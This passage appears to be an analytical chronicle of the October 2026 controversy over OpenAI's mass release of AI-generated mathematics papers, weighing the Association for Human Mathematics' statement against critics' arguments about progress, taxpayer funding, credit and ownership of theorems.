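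The AHM's strongest evidence is AGMAI's request. The AHM wrote that the advisers had opened their recommendations by saying that companies should not test advanced problems on internal models, which is a fair paraphrase. AGMAI made the request in its first paragraph, in unusually direct language, and OpenAI did not comply. In its announcement, the company did not mention the request but wrote that it was important "to continue to evaluate our internal frontier models on mathematics", because this would help it build better tools for scientists.

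It is less certain whether OpenAI kept working on the released problems after 29 September. The company had reported more than 100 solved problems on 21 September, and the release two weeks later was much larger. The folder for the zeta function paper is dated 30 September, and the one for Hilbert's tenth problem is dated 6 October. But these dates may only show when OpenAI finished a version, since another folder is dated 7 October, the day after the release. The model could have found many of the proofs before AGMAI asked the company to stop.

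The AHM went too far when it called this request the "central premise" of AGMAI's position. AGMAI said it had written its recommendations with the companies' existing practice in mind, so most of the document assumes that the testing is happening. Its opening request is a protest against that testing, and the detailed advice would be unnecessary if companies complied with the request. The October statement does not mention that AGMAI also wanted the results published quickly.

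"Total disregard for the norms of scientific research" is also an exaggeration. OpenAI partly met some of AGMAI's conditions and publicly acknowledged that it had to do better on others. It did break an important norm, which AGMAI described as the expectation that authors understand their own argument, have checked it and take full responsibility for it. Most of these papers had no such author. AGMAI responded by writing rules for papers that nobody understands, whereas the AHM treated the problem as grounds for rejecting the whole exercise. The AHM also said that the norms keep mathematics trustworthy, but as far as correctness goes, a proof that has passed Lean, with a formal statement people have checked, is at least as trustworthy as one two referees have read.

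The statement also says that OpenAI claimed to "derive its legitimacy" from AGMAI. OpenAI never used those words. It said in September that the group would help guide how it reviewed and communicated results, and in October that it had "drawn on" the group's advice. OpenAI mentioned the advisers in the second paragraph of its announcement, presumably hoping to benefit from their reputation, and Hairer had predicted that companies would try to spin the group's advice. But OpenAI did not say that AGMAI had approved the release. AGMAI had stated on its home page that it had no power over any company's decisions and that each company was responsible for its own.

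### Progress, power and the call to stop

In its most important sentence, the AHM rejects OpenAI's "assertion that this release advances our subject". Records can't settle this disagreement, because the two sides mean different things by an advance. If mathematics advances whenever someone establishes an important truth, the release advanced it a great deal. The number theorist Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, described the zeta function theorem as a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Four other papers in the release cite the theorem, and Leech and colleagues had found an outside follow-up by 10 October.

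If progress means that people understand more than before, hardly any could have occurred by 7 October, because nobody had had time to read the papers. Scientific American expected mathematicians to need months to find out whether the proofs contained new ideas or mostly recombined known techniques. On this definition, the AHM could reasonably have said that it was too early to tell. Instead, it issued a flat rejection one day after the release, which required judging hundreds of papers that its members could not yet have studied.

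The Association had a stronger case in the second half of the same sentence, where it urged people to be sceptical about the value of "this publication model". This criticises how OpenAI published its results, and the missing prompts and company-controlled repository support the criticism, however good the theorems turn out to be.

The AHM then called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power". The size of the release certainly showed what the model could do, at a speed no university department could match. Whether OpenAI meant it as a show of strength is a matter of interpretation. The company had a commercial reason to impress people, since it planned to release the model, and AGMAI had strongly advised against using mathematical results as "marketing vehicles". However, AGMAI did not object to publishing many results at once. It foresaw that a company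 might do this and asked only for an extra document explaining the whole set. The release could also have been both scholarship and a demonstration of power, since a paper can be careful mathematics and still advertise the company that produced it.

The AHM ended by urging mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". Its own members had already promised not to work with any commercial AI company, so the appeal was aimed at everyone else, including, on a plain reading, the nine members of AGMAI. The AHM was therefore relying on the authority of a group whose work it wanted to end. Its position was still consistent, because advisers have a good reason to leave a company that ignores them, and OpenAI had disregarded AGMAI's first request. But OpenAI had followed some of the group's advice on publication, for example by releasing the number of attempted problems, which AGMAI had specifically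 requested. A mathematician deciding whether to leave had to weigh those modest gains against the company's refusal to stop the testing.

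## 7 and 8 October: the first replies online

Criticism of the October statement appeared on X within hours. Brett Hall, an Australian podcaster who mostly discusses the ideas of the physicist David Deutsch, asked people to reread the statement with "oncologists" in place of "mathematicians". Andreas Kirsch, a machine-learning researcher who has worked at Google DeepMind, said mathematicians might turn their field into a guild. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on language models, told the critics they were siding with a company that does not serve them.

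None of the three does mathematical research for a living. Kirsch has worked for a competitor of OpenAI, and AHM members promise not to work for AI companies. Hall has no known position at an AI company. Gebru has criticised the industry for years. Their backgrounds may explain which side each of them took, but readers can judge Hall's and Kirsch's arguments without considering those backgrounds.

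### Tao's repost and the forums

The statement went up on Tao's blog at about 5 p.m. California time, 26 hours after OpenAI released its files, and many people probably came across it there. Tao filed it under "guest blog" and "opinion" and added no words of approval. Hosting it did not amount to an endorsement, and neither had hosting the announcement by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence in September. He also commented on the release under his own name that day, in an essay he shared with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus.

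Readers of the blog responded quickly. At one point the seven newest comments on the site were all under the AHM's statement. Three were anonymous, so nobody can check whether their writers had ties to an AI company.

On 8 October, a 35-comment thread on the technology forum Slashdot opened with an argument about OpenAI rather than the AHM. One user agreed with the suggestion that the proofs were mostly mash-ups of existing techniques. Another said that several mathematicians had traced a proof in one paper to their own private chats with OpenAI's software. A third replied that the chats were only "allegedly" private, and that mathematicians weren't necessarily competent with computers. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence. The exchange was part of the quarrel over credit, and much of the anger online that week had nothing to do with the AHM.

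In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained of "an ignorant cheering section" on social media that applauded without asking basic scientific questions. His complaint should not count as a defence of the AHM, because he was writing about people who celebrated the release and published the essay several hours before Tao reposted the statement.

### How many people saw the criticism

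One tracker of discussion on X counted four posts in the first hours, with about 16,700 views in total. X counts a view whenever a post appears on someone's screen, and the same person can add several views, so probably far fewer than 16,700 people saw the posts.

View counts also don't measure agreement, since a view can come from someone who dislikes the post or scrolls past without reading it. The copy of OpenAI's announcement in Marcus's essay shows 15.2 million views and 33,300 likes, or about one like for every 450 views. At that rate, 16,700 views would bring fewer than 40 likes.

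OpenAI's post had about 900 times as many views as the four posts combined. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI has a huge following and its post had probably been up for longer, but it gives some idea of scale. The tracker's figure is good evidence that criticism of the AHM started at once and that its first measured audience was small. The figure leaves out other websites and any posts the tracker missed, and it covers only the first few hours, so it doesn't measure how many people the criticism eventually reached.

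### The oncology comparison

With Hall's substitution, the AHM's complaint becomes that oncologists did not ask for this work, and its verdict becomes that oncologists reject a company's claim to have advanced their subject. If the company had published several hundred documents describing new cancer treatments and a doctors' association had answered in those words, most people would be appalled, because cancer research exists for people who have cancer. It would hardly matter whether the doctors had wanted the treatments or had hoped to discover them themselves. By the same reasoning, mathematics does not exist for mathematicians, and they have no business complaining when somebody else does it.

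The substitution attributes the words to the whole profession, which is a little unfair to mathematicians, though the AHM encouraged that reading by writing "mathematicians" where it could have written "we". Siobhan Roberts reported that mathematicians were split between excitement and alarm in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026).

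The medical version is so shocking because a patient who takes an effective drug gets better whether or not anybody knows why it works. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and people used it for headaches for some seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out how it relieves pain in 1971. Doctors want to understand a drug mainly so that they can use it safely and find better ones.

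In mathematics, the nearest equivalent of a patient may be a reader who badly wants to know the answer to a question. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) includes Xiaolei Wu's account of reading the list of results. Wu, a group theorist, was on holiday in China when it arrived. The list included almost all the major open problems in Wu's field. One was the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture that two ways of measuring the dimension of a group always agree. OpenAI's model had found that they sometimes differ. Wu's reaction was "not so surprising, perhaps, but how?"

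If the proof is correct, a mathematician in Wu's position benefits even before reading it. Nobody needs to spend another year trying to prove a false conjecture, and other people can use the result in their own work. But many mathematicians wanted to know how the problem could be solved, and they can learn that only by reading the proof. Henry Wilton, who cared about more than a dozen of the problems on the list, expected that checking and digesting the proofs would take months. He had already noticed that the write-ups varied wildly in quality.

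Some readers got further than this almost immediately. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a manifold (a space that looks flat up close) with an object from ergodic theory, a different part of mathematics. Within a night he found the trick, and two papers that had used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative. For Sauer, the release was already more than a list of answers. The difference between a cure and an unread proof can therefore shrink quickly when the right specialist reads the proof.

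Hall's comparison also leaves out how doctors respond to a new cure. If a company posted several hundred treatments online, doctors would want trials, and an account of how the company had arrived at each treatment, before giving them to patients. An oncologist who urged the public to show "due skepticism" would be doing the job properly, so the comparison doesn't weaken the AHM's criticism of how OpenAI published its results. It is still a good argument against the AHM's denial that the release advances mathematics. Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, and if the same share of the treatments had already passed a reliable test, no sensible oncologist would say that medicine had gained nothing.

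Medicine is cautious because a bad drug can kill people, whereas a bad proof mostly wastes its readers' time. A check in Lean can also rule out logical errors before anyone reads the proof. Mathematicians therefore have less reason than oncologists to want a release held back, so on this point the comparison favors the AHM more than it should.

### Whether applications narrow the gap

Mathematics does help patients. CT scanners, which oncologists use to find tumours, build a picture of the inside of the body from X-rays taken at many angles. Johann Radon published the mathematics for this in 1917, with no thought of medicine. The physicist Allan Cormack needed it in the 1950s but didn't know about Radon's paper, so he worked out a solution himself. The example supports Hall, because people with cancer have benefited from a theorem that almost none of them have read. It also supports the AHM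 a little, because Radon's theorem was in print for decades but could not help anyone until a person who understood the mathematics connected it to the problem.

András Juhász of Oxford made the general point later in October, in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026). He wrote that people developed large parts of pure mathematics because they found it beautiful and difficult, and that many of the results later turned out to be useful. He admitted that he too feared for his job, but he thought mathematicians should protect the human ability to understand mathematics, not keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working. If nobody can predict which theorems will matter, delaying all of them also delays the useful ones.

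The results in the October release varied in their immediate practical value. Leech and colleagues rated the practicality of the best-known one, the theorem about the zeta function, as "none". The theorem does have a use in the Miller–Rabin test, a common way to check whether a large number is prime using a series of randomly chosen trials. A number that is not prime has at most a one-in-four chance of passing each trial, so after 40 trials the chance of a mistake is less than one in a septillion (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). The new theorem lets a programmer replace the random trials with a fixed list, which removes that chance entirely. But the random version is already fast, and its chance of error was too small to worry anyone.

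Other results could matter more. Scientific American, in the passage that Slashdot quoted, mentioned improvements to some of the world's most important computer algorithms. An algorithm is the closest thing in the release to a drug, because a person can benefit from a faster program without understanding the proof behind it. But a method that is faster in theory may help only with inputs larger than anyone will ever have. Hall's comparison is therefore strongest for a usable algorithm and weakest for a theorem like the one about the zeta function, which for now is valuable almost entirely for what mathematicians can learn from it or build on it.

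### What "did not ask" means

Hall's criticism is most damaging if the AHM meant that people need mathematicians' permission to solve mathematical problems. The sentence "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" can easily be read that way. People may prove theorems that nobody asked for, and mathematicians would be claiming much more control over their field than oncologists do if they said otherwise.

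The rest of the statement suggests a different meaning. The Association for Human Mathematics next discusses AGMAI's request, which OpenAI had ignored, and the norms that keep mathematics "trustworthy, ethically researched, and in the public interest". It doesn't call for a ban, and the only people it urges to stop doing something are mathematicians who work with OpenAI. Read as a whole, the passage is a complaint about how OpenAI behaved after mathematicians had told it what they wanted.

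People outside the AHM had understood AGMAI's request in similar terms. Peter Woit of Columbia University, in *A Modest Proposal*, called it a "strong demand" and praised the group's recommendations. Such a demand has no legal force, so a company can reject it, but critics can still say that the company behaved badly. OpenAI implicitly accepted that mathematicians' expectations were relevant when it said that it had been consulting AGMAI "to develop best practices".

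Wilton set out the complaint about norms in more detail on 8 October, though he was writing about OpenAI and not answering the AHM's critics. He objected that the papers named no authors and that the company did not submit them to journals. He also thought it unjust that the company's models had learned to reason from work that mathematicians had shared for free. He and Marcus both complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how often the model failed. That complaint soon lost much of its force, because the figure of about 4,000 attempted problems was public by 10 October. The other complaints do not depend on any right to forbid research, and an oncologist could make most of them about a drug company without seeming strange.

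One of Wilton's arguments comes closer to what Hall was attacking. He described open problems as "a resource that the mathematical community developed over decades or even centuries", which gives researchers long-term goals and a way to measure progress. The description is accurate, and a company that solves hundreds of problems at once uses up something that students and their supervisors were relying on. But nobody would call an uncured cancer a resource for oncologists. Mathematicians who want sympathy for the loss have to explain why an unsolved problem is worth more to them than a solved one is to everyone else. Wilton's best answer is that they risk losing the structure that trains people to understand the solutions.

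### The guild

Kirsch warned that the AHM's attitude could lead mathematicians to act like a guild. A medieval guild was an association of people in one trade who controlled who could practise it in their town. Guilds trained apprentices and set standards of workmanship, but they also kept out competitors. Members could sincerely believe they were protecting quality while they were protecting their own incomes. The worry is that mathematicians might do the same by refusing to recognise correct results because the wrong people, or machines, had produced them.

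The Association for Human Mathematics has none of a guild's powers. A mathematician who never joins can still do research, publish and teach, and the association made participation in its working groups voluntary even for members. Members who refuse to help OpenAI withhold their own labour, as people do in a boycott, whereas a guild stops other people from working.

But Kirsch said only that mathematicians *might* create a guild, so the AHM's plans are better evidence. It has working groups on hiring and journals, two areas where mathematicians do control entry to their profession. It also calls for "large-scale coordination" on its home page. A journal would be enforcing an ordinary standard if it required authors to understand their papers and take responsibility for them. Rejecting a correct, well-explained and properly cited paper because an AI model had found the main idea would be much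 closer to what Kirsch feared, as would a department's hiring only people who had sworn off AI. The AHM had not proposed either restriction by 8 October.

Mathematics also has a decent record of accepting discoveries from outside the profession when they come with an explanation. In 2022 David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, discovered a single shape that can cover an infinite floor but never in a repeating pattern. Mathematicians had sought such a shape for decades, and they were delighted when he wrote it up with three researchers. His co-authors supplied a proof and could answer questions about it. The AHM could defend that kind of norm without becoming a guild that asks for credentials first.

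### Gebru's defence

Gebru replied that the critics were siding with a company that does not serve them. This does not rebut the oncology comparison, because a patient may welcome a cure from a company that cares only about profit. It also doesn't fit Kirsch especially well, since OpenAI competes with a company he has worked for. And a person can find the AHM's statement arrogant without supporting OpenAI.

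She did identify the company's role, which Hall's oncology comparison almost leaves out by putting doctors on one side and the public on the other. OpenAI gave away the manuscripts, but it kept the model that wrote them and decided which problems to try and when to share the answers. People who defend the release as a gift to the public still have to ask what the public can do if OpenAI keeps the next set of results to itself. That is a reason to scrutinise the company, but it does not make the AHM's rejection of the theorems more convincing.

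The AHM did not answer its critics on its *Statements* page, where the October statement remained the only entry. That left outsiders such as Gebru to defend it, and they said more about OpenAI than about whether mathematicians could speak for mathematics.

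## 8 October: the PJ Media column on taxpayers and ownership

Hall and Kirsch criticised the October statement without asking who pays mathematicians. Scott Pinsker (2026) raised that question on the afternoon of 8 October in *Rage Against the Machine*, a column for PJ Media, a conservative American opinion site owned by Townhall Media. The rest of his headline reads "Mathematicians Declare War on AI — While Taxpayers Foot the Bill!" According to the one-line summary, mathematicians oppose AI breakthroughs "despite taxpayer funding". The word "despite" implies that people who live on public money have less right than others to object.

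"War on AI" is an exaggeration as a description of the October statement, which urged mathematicians to stop working with one company. It is closer to the AHM's home page, which calls AI tools a fundamental threat. It is wrong about mathematicians in general, since AGMAI's members were advising OpenAI that same week.

Critics of the October statement argued that taxpayers pay for much mathematical research, that people who work at public expense do not own what they produce, and that the AHM was therefore arrogant to speak as if mathematics belonged to mathematicians. They were right that mathematicians do not own mathematics, but the reason they gave is false.

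### What taxpayers pay for

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields outside medicine, is the main federal supporter of academic mathematics in the United States. In recent years its Division of Mathematical Sciences has spent roughly $250 million a year, about 3% of the agency's budget, or some 75 cents per American. Other agencies, including the defence and energy departments, also fund mathematics.

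Grants are the smaller part of the public money that supports most mathematicians. State universities pay their professors out of state funds and tuition fees, largely to teach. Private universities rely more on fees, gifts and endowments. Federal grants top up these salaries, but the NSF normally covers no more than two months of a professor's pay each year. The rest of a grant goes to graduate students, postdocs, travel, conferences and the university's overheads. Many professors have no grant at all. Taxpayers therefore pay for a great deal of American mathematics, but they may fund a state university professor's full salary and contribute very little to that of a Princeton professor without a grant.

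Federal research funding was also under pressure. The White House asked Congress to cut the NSF's budget for the 2026 financial year by more than half, to about $3.9 billion, but Congress provided about $8.75 billion. In the summer of 2025 the NSF had suspended grants to the University of California, Los Angeles, including Tao's, until a federal judge ordered it to restore them. According to a June 2026 essay in Boston Review, 200 mathematics PhDs were lost that year to cuts in American graduate programmes. *The Mathematicians Are the AI Higher Ed Canary* (Saunders, 2026) notes that the NSF counts about 2,000 new American doctorates in mathematics and statistics a year, so the loss is roughly a tenth.

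It is harder to say what the public gets for its money. A mathematician writing in Boston Review reported that "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten NSF grant proposals from their own department that year, often in the first sentence. One department is a small sample, and applicants write what they think reviewers want to read. But these mathematicians did ask for public money to pursue understanding, so when the AHM insists on understanding, it is defending something they told the government they would provide.

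The same essay contains material that a sceptical taxpayer could use. It opens by recalling that the eminent mathematician Pierre Deligne chose his career after learning that "one could earn one's living by playing". Stefaan Vaes told the Queen of Belgium that mathematicians do their work because they like it. The technology journalist Wendy Grossman began *Mathslopapocalypse* (Grossman, 2026), a column hostile to OpenAI's release, with a specialist who thought that perhaps 20 or 30 people in the world could understand her work. If the benefit of a theorem is the understanding it brings, and only 30 people ever understand it, taxpayers may reasonably ask what they are paying for.

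The usual answer is that those 30 people also teach, and that their subject may one day prove useful, as Radon's theorem did.

### Whose taxpayers, and whose time

The complaint about American taxpayers does not fit the Association for Human Mathematics very well, because the association does not restrict membership by nationality or country. A member in Toronto or Paris may never have cost American taxpayers anything.

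Critics can fix the argument by referring to taxpayers in general. It may then apply better to European members than to American ones, because most European universities depend on the state, and researchers at the CNRS, France's national research centre, are civil servants. It still doesn't apply to people at private universities who have no public grant.

Public employees also normally keep the right to criticise a company or turn down outside work. American universities commonly let professors spend part of their time consulting for businesses. A professor who refuses to consult for OpenAI costs the public nothing directly and, if anything, has more time for the job taxpayers fund.

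Taxpayers have a better complaint about the AI-free caucus, whose members promise not to prompt AI tools in their research. If a mathematician on a public grant spends three years on a question that a model could settle in an afternoon, the public has paid for the mathematician's preference. Leech and colleagues roughly estimate that the computing for an average result in the October release cost between $100 and $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, all 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million, less than a fiftieth of what the NSF's mathematics division spends in a year.

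That comparison is too favourable to OpenAI because it leaves out the cost of training the model and of producing the mathematics it relied on. It also treats a grant as the purchase of an answer, although much of the money goes towards training people. But the caucus would need to show that its way of working produces better mathematicians, and the AHM has so far offered no evidence of this. The October statement did not ask anyone to join the caucus, so the complaint is an objection to a promise some members made and has little bearing on the statement.

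The NSF evidently sees no conflict between mathematics and AI. It supports a new Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics at Carnegie Mellon University, which aims to help mathematicians use the new tools. American taxpayers are therefore funding AI in mathematics as well as some of the people who object to it.

### Who owns a theorem

People can "own" mathematics in at least three senses: they might hold a theorem as legal property, deserve credit for discovering it, or have authority over how their profession works. Critics who say mathematicians do not own mathematics are right about legal property, but the AHM never claimed it.

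American copyright law protects the wording and diagrams of a mathematical paper but expressly excludes ideas, principles and discoveries. Anyone may therefore state a theorem in their own words, use it, teach it or build a product on it without asking the person who proved it. They may also reuse the reasoning in a proof, as long as they don't copy the text.

Patent law gives a similar result. The Supreme Court has long held that nobody can patent a law of nature or an abstract idea. In 1972 it rejected a patent on a method for converting numbers from one binary format to another, because the patent would in practice have covered the algorithm itself. In 1981 it accepted one on a process for curing rubber, in which a computer kept applying a well-known equation to decide when to open the mould. The inventors could control that process but not the equation.

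A theorem is free for everyone to use, whether it was proved on a private income or at a state university. When mathematics leads to a patentable invention, public funding doesn't necessarily make the invention public property. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) patented the RSA encryption system in 1983, although the Navy and the NSF had helped to pay for the research. The government kept some rights, but the university owned the patent and could charge for licences until 2000. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 generally lets American universities keep patents on inventions they make with federal money. So the fact that taxpayers paid for something doesn't, in general, show that the people who made it don't own it.

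Neither OpenAI nor mathematicians own the theorems in OpenAI's release. OpenAI may not own most of the text either, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that American copyright requires a human author, and an AI model wrote nearly all of these manuscripts.

Credit differs from property. Andrew Wiles deserves credit for proving Fermat's Last Theorem, but he cannot stop anyone from using it. Credit matters because it persuades people to share their work early. The economist Dean Baker gave an example in *AI Didn't Steal the Mathematician's Work, Sam Altman Did* (Baker, 2026), published during the Navier–Stokes credit dispute. He imagined a professor presenting unfinished work at a seminar, where a listener spots the one or two missing steps. The listener is expected to tell the speaker, who finishes the paper and either acknowledges the help or adds the listener as a co-author. Baker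 argued that if AI companies could take such work and present it as theirs, researchers would lose the openness that has served science for centuries. He said he could not judge whether OpenAI had done this.

Who paid the professor makes no difference in Baker's example. Funding a proof does not make taxpayers its authors, and a listener who stole the idea could not excuse the theft by pointing out that the professor had a public salary. The funding argument is therefore irrelevant to mathematicians' complaints about credit. It is also irrelevant to most of the October statement, because the Association for Human Mathematics did not claim credit for anything. The association mentioned accusations of plagiarism against OpenAI but did not name any theorem in the release that the company had taken from somebody else.

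### Authority and arrogance

The AHM did claim authority over standards. It said that OpenAI had disregarded norms, that mathematicians share a vision of progress, and that the release does not advance "our subject". People say "our language" or "our town" without claiming to own them, and nothing else in the text suggests that the AHM was claiming ownership, though a hostile reader could take "our" that way.

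Public funding gives professions some of this authority. Government officials cannot tell whether a proposal in algebraic geometry is good, so the NSF asks other researchers to judge its intellectual merit and wider benefits. Taxpayers also pay judges, and nobody concludes that taxpayers should decide the cases. In both professions the public pays for expert judgement, which would be of little use if the public could overrule it.

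This authority has limits that help the critics. Elected representatives decide how much to spend and what the money is for, and they can change their minds. Experts also have much more authority to judge the quality of the work than to decide who should be allowed to do it. The AHM doesn't hold the profession's authority. It had 808 members in early October, and Saunders thought the number of mathematics PhDs worldwide was probably in the low hundreds of thousands. The charge of arrogance is justified where the AHM spoke for mathematicians as a whole in its October statement, which it does not claim to do on its home page.

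The criticism is also fair because the AHM appealed to the public without explaining what people outside the profession stood to lose. It said that the norms it was defending keep mathematics in the public interest, and it asked the public to be sceptical of OpenAI's way of publishing. But a taxpayer who knows no mathematics would learn from the statement that mathematicians had not asked for this work and did not recognise it as progress, not why anyone else should mind.

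The AHM could have made a better case by taking the argument about expertise from its home page and adding that the public needs people who can tell whether a mathematical claim is true and what follows from it. Taxpayers could reject that argument, but they could hardly call it arrogant, since it concerns their interests as well as mathematicians'.

Even if the AHM's statement was arrogant, that is no reason to think the AHM is wrong. Critics of the statement's tone still have to address AGMAI's request that companies stop testing advanced problems on internal models, which came from people nobody had accused of rudeness.

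Two months later, Mark Braverman, a computer scientist at Princeton, used the word "owning" in another sense in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026). He objected that asking what will happen to mathematics turns researchers into spectators, and he wanted them to ask what they want to happen instead. His host, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, summarised the theme as mathematicians' "imposing our will" about which mathematics is interesting and worth doing. Mathematicians can own mathematics in this sense without anyone's permission and without excluding anyone. An AI company can prove whatever it likes, and mathematicians can decline to be interested. But mathematicians cannot make that choice for taxpayers, who may care about different questions and are free to fund them.

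### The opposite conclusion from public funding

Taxpayer funding of mathematics can also be used to argue against OpenAI. Public money had paid for much of the work its models learned from, yet the company kept the model behind the October release to itself.

The day after Pinsker's column, Ahmed Abbes, a mathematician who works in France, and Haynes Miller, a mathematician at MIT, made a similar argument in *The AI Invasion Has Come for Mathematics* (2026). They compared AI companies to a colonial power that takes value out of a territory and sends it home, with no interest in developing the local economy. They pointed out that wealthy universities can afford licences for the best models and poorer ones cannot, just as poorer universities have struggled to pay for journals. The federal government had addressed the journal problem in biomedicine by requiring public access to the research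 it funds. Abbes and Miller wanted it to go further with AI and guarantee fair access to high-performance language models as a right.

The colonial comparison is overdone. An occupying power takes land and crops that the inhabitants can no longer use, whereas anyone can still read every paper that OpenAI's models learned from. Open problems are the only thing the company used up. The proposal about access is more useful because it responds to the grievance with something a government could do. It also differs from the AHM's position. Abbes and Miller accepted that generative AI is here to stay and wanted more people to have it, while the AHM wants mathematicians to keep their distance from the companies that sell it.

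The sums involved strengthen the case for some public role. The title of Cutts (2026), *OpenAI is turning math into a pay-to-win game*, borrows a term for video games in which players who spend more can beat those who play better. OpenAI had spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes in under four days, which no university department could have matched, however talented. The Boston Review essayist estimated that the stock-market value of the ventures applying AI to mathematics would pay for 200 mathematics PhDs a year for the next 500 years. That figure only indicates scale, because market value is not cash that anyone could spend on students.

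Critics of the AHM can reasonably answer that mathematicians publish so that other people can learn from their work, and have never charged those who do. An engineer who learns calculus from a state university's free lecture notes owes the state taxes, but not a share of the bridges she builds. Nobody has ever required scientists who used public research to hand over their laboratories along with their results. OpenAI paid for its own computing and gave the results away, so taxpayers received solutions to more than 200 open problems at no further cost. The public access rule that Abbes and Miller cited covers papers, and OpenAI had put all its papers online.

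This answer works better for the theorems than for the model. An engineer who learns from free notes competes with other engineers who have read the same notes. But when only one company can use a tool that settles in hours what others have worked on for years, the others cannot compete by reading more. AGMAI had this in mind when it warned of a two-tier system. OpenAI said it meant to release the model, which would answer much of the objection if ordinary departments could afford it. Until then, public funding gives taxpayers a reason to want access to the model but no legal claim to it, just as it gives OpenAI's critics no claim to the theorems.

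### Hammond and other columnists

Not all conservative commentary was hostile to the AHM's concerns. On 13 October the Washington Examiner, another conservative American outlet, published *AI breakthroughs still need human understanding* by Alexander Hammond, a writer on human progress. Hammond (2026) welcomed the speed at which AI was producing mathematical discoveries but held that human understanding remains essential to innovation. In another version of the title, machines can crunch numbers but "humans still need to understand them".

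The AHM had closed its statement by asking for a vision of science that "centers human understanding", so Hammond and the Association agree that human understanding is valuable but differ over whether the release served it. For Hammond, the discoveries come first and people then have to make sense of them, which gives mathematicians plenty to do and the public a reason to keep paying them. The AHM refused to call the discoveries progress at all. Hammond's position is easier to defend to a taxpayer, since nobody has to turn down a correct theorem to accept it. But it depends on someone funding the work of understanding, at a time when American universities were cutting the places where people learn to do it.

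Pinsker's summary, by contrast, presents mathematicians as opponents of breakthroughs who should know better because they receive public money. Readers of the two outlets could have formed very different ideas of the role of mathematicians.

Other columnists wrote mainly about the release. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (Frank, 2026), the astrophysicist Adam Frank called the results "without a doubt an achievement, full stop", a concession the AHM would not make. He also stressed that people had given the machines the problems and the history of earlier work on them, and he doubted the larger claims that AI would soon "solve physics". Grossman, whose view was closer to the AHM's, described mathematics as highly social and collaborative, even in subjects that only a few dozen people can follow, and called the release the opposite. Her objection holds even if every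 proof is correct, and it does not concern who owns mathematics.

Some of the most careful criticism of mathematicians' motives predates the October statement. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI* (Cowen, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen responded to the Fields medallists' declaration but did not accept the most cynical interpretations of it. He admitted that he would dislike it if AI made his own way of thinking about economics less valuable, because much of his status rests on it. But he expected AI to bring economics enormous benefits, most of which current practitioners could not foresee. He drew on Frédéric Bastiat, the nineteenth-century French economist who warned against judging a policy only by its visible effects. It is easy to see what mathematicians stand to lose, but most of the people who will gain from new theorems don't know it yet.

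Cowen's version of the complaint is stronger than the taxpayer version. It doesn't depend on who pays mathematicians or what they own, so it applies equally to a professor in Paris and to one with a private income. Cowen also treats mathematicians as honest people who may be poor judges of a change that threatens them. The AHM could reply that AI companies are no better placed to judge, since they stand to gain from the same change, and that harms are as hard to foresee as benefits.

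## October 2026: indignation, worry and fascination among mathematicians

On 8 October, the day Pinsker's column appeared, the Spanish technology site Xataka published a broader account of how mathematicians felt, *Una parte de la comunidad matemática está en pie de guerra* (López, 2026). López wrote that some were indignant, others worried and many fascinated, and that all had good reasons. As evidence of indignation, she quoted much of the October statement under a heading about the most critical mathematicians. She attributed the strength of feeling to what AI could now do, citing the Navier–Stokes result and the theorem about the zeta function.

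These were all reactions to OpenAI. López used the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) as an example of mathematicians' anger, not as a target of it, so her report is more about the quarrel with the company than about the backlash. Her three groups also overlap, because many mathematicians had more than one of these reactions at once.

### Indignation at the way OpenAI published

Some of the harshest remarks about the papers came from people who admired the results. Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, called the release a watershed in the history of mathematics and credited it with "some tremendous ideas". He also called the papers "atrociously written" and said that they violate mathematicians' expectations about attribution and that some are wrong.

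Melissa Lee, an Australian mathematician, told a similar story in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). A senior colleague of hers found one of his favourite problems on the list and tried to read the solution. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee then asked an OpenAI chatbot about the release, and it called at least one high-profile result "a serious hallucination". The chatbot's answer is poor evidence against the proof, since a chatbot can misjudge a paper it cannot follow. The colleague's difficulty is better evidence, because he knew the problem and wanted to understand the solution.

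OpenAI had said that it wanted to enable further progress in mathematics, but Lee thought that unreadable papers were a strange way to do that. She suggested that the company might have wanted to distract from the Navier–Stokes dispute, or to strengthen the impression that its models were approaching human-level intelligence before it sold shares to the public, reportedly at a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. The timing is consistent with either motive but doesn't prove it.

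Gambhir (2026), in *Why are we even doing all this?*, expressed the same suspicion through satire. He wrote that every academic dreams as a child of seeing a corporate robot burn a rainforest to produce 700 barely readable facts "as part of a marketing gimmick to raise hype for an IPO". Gambhir is a theoretical particle physicist, so his essay shows that the anger had spread beyond mathematics. He also mocked his own field, imagining physicists who stay silent while AI companies come for the mathematicians, and who are delighted when their own turn comes because they get free access to the models.

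### Worry about students, referees and lost problems

Tao told The New York Times that senior academics like him are less threatened than people starting out. He was doing very little mathematics. "I'm on a war footing," he said in an interview for Bumiller's (2026) profile, *Why One of the World’s Greatest Mathematicians Is on a ‘War Footing’*. He gave the interview days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, so his mood predated the October release and the AHM's statement.

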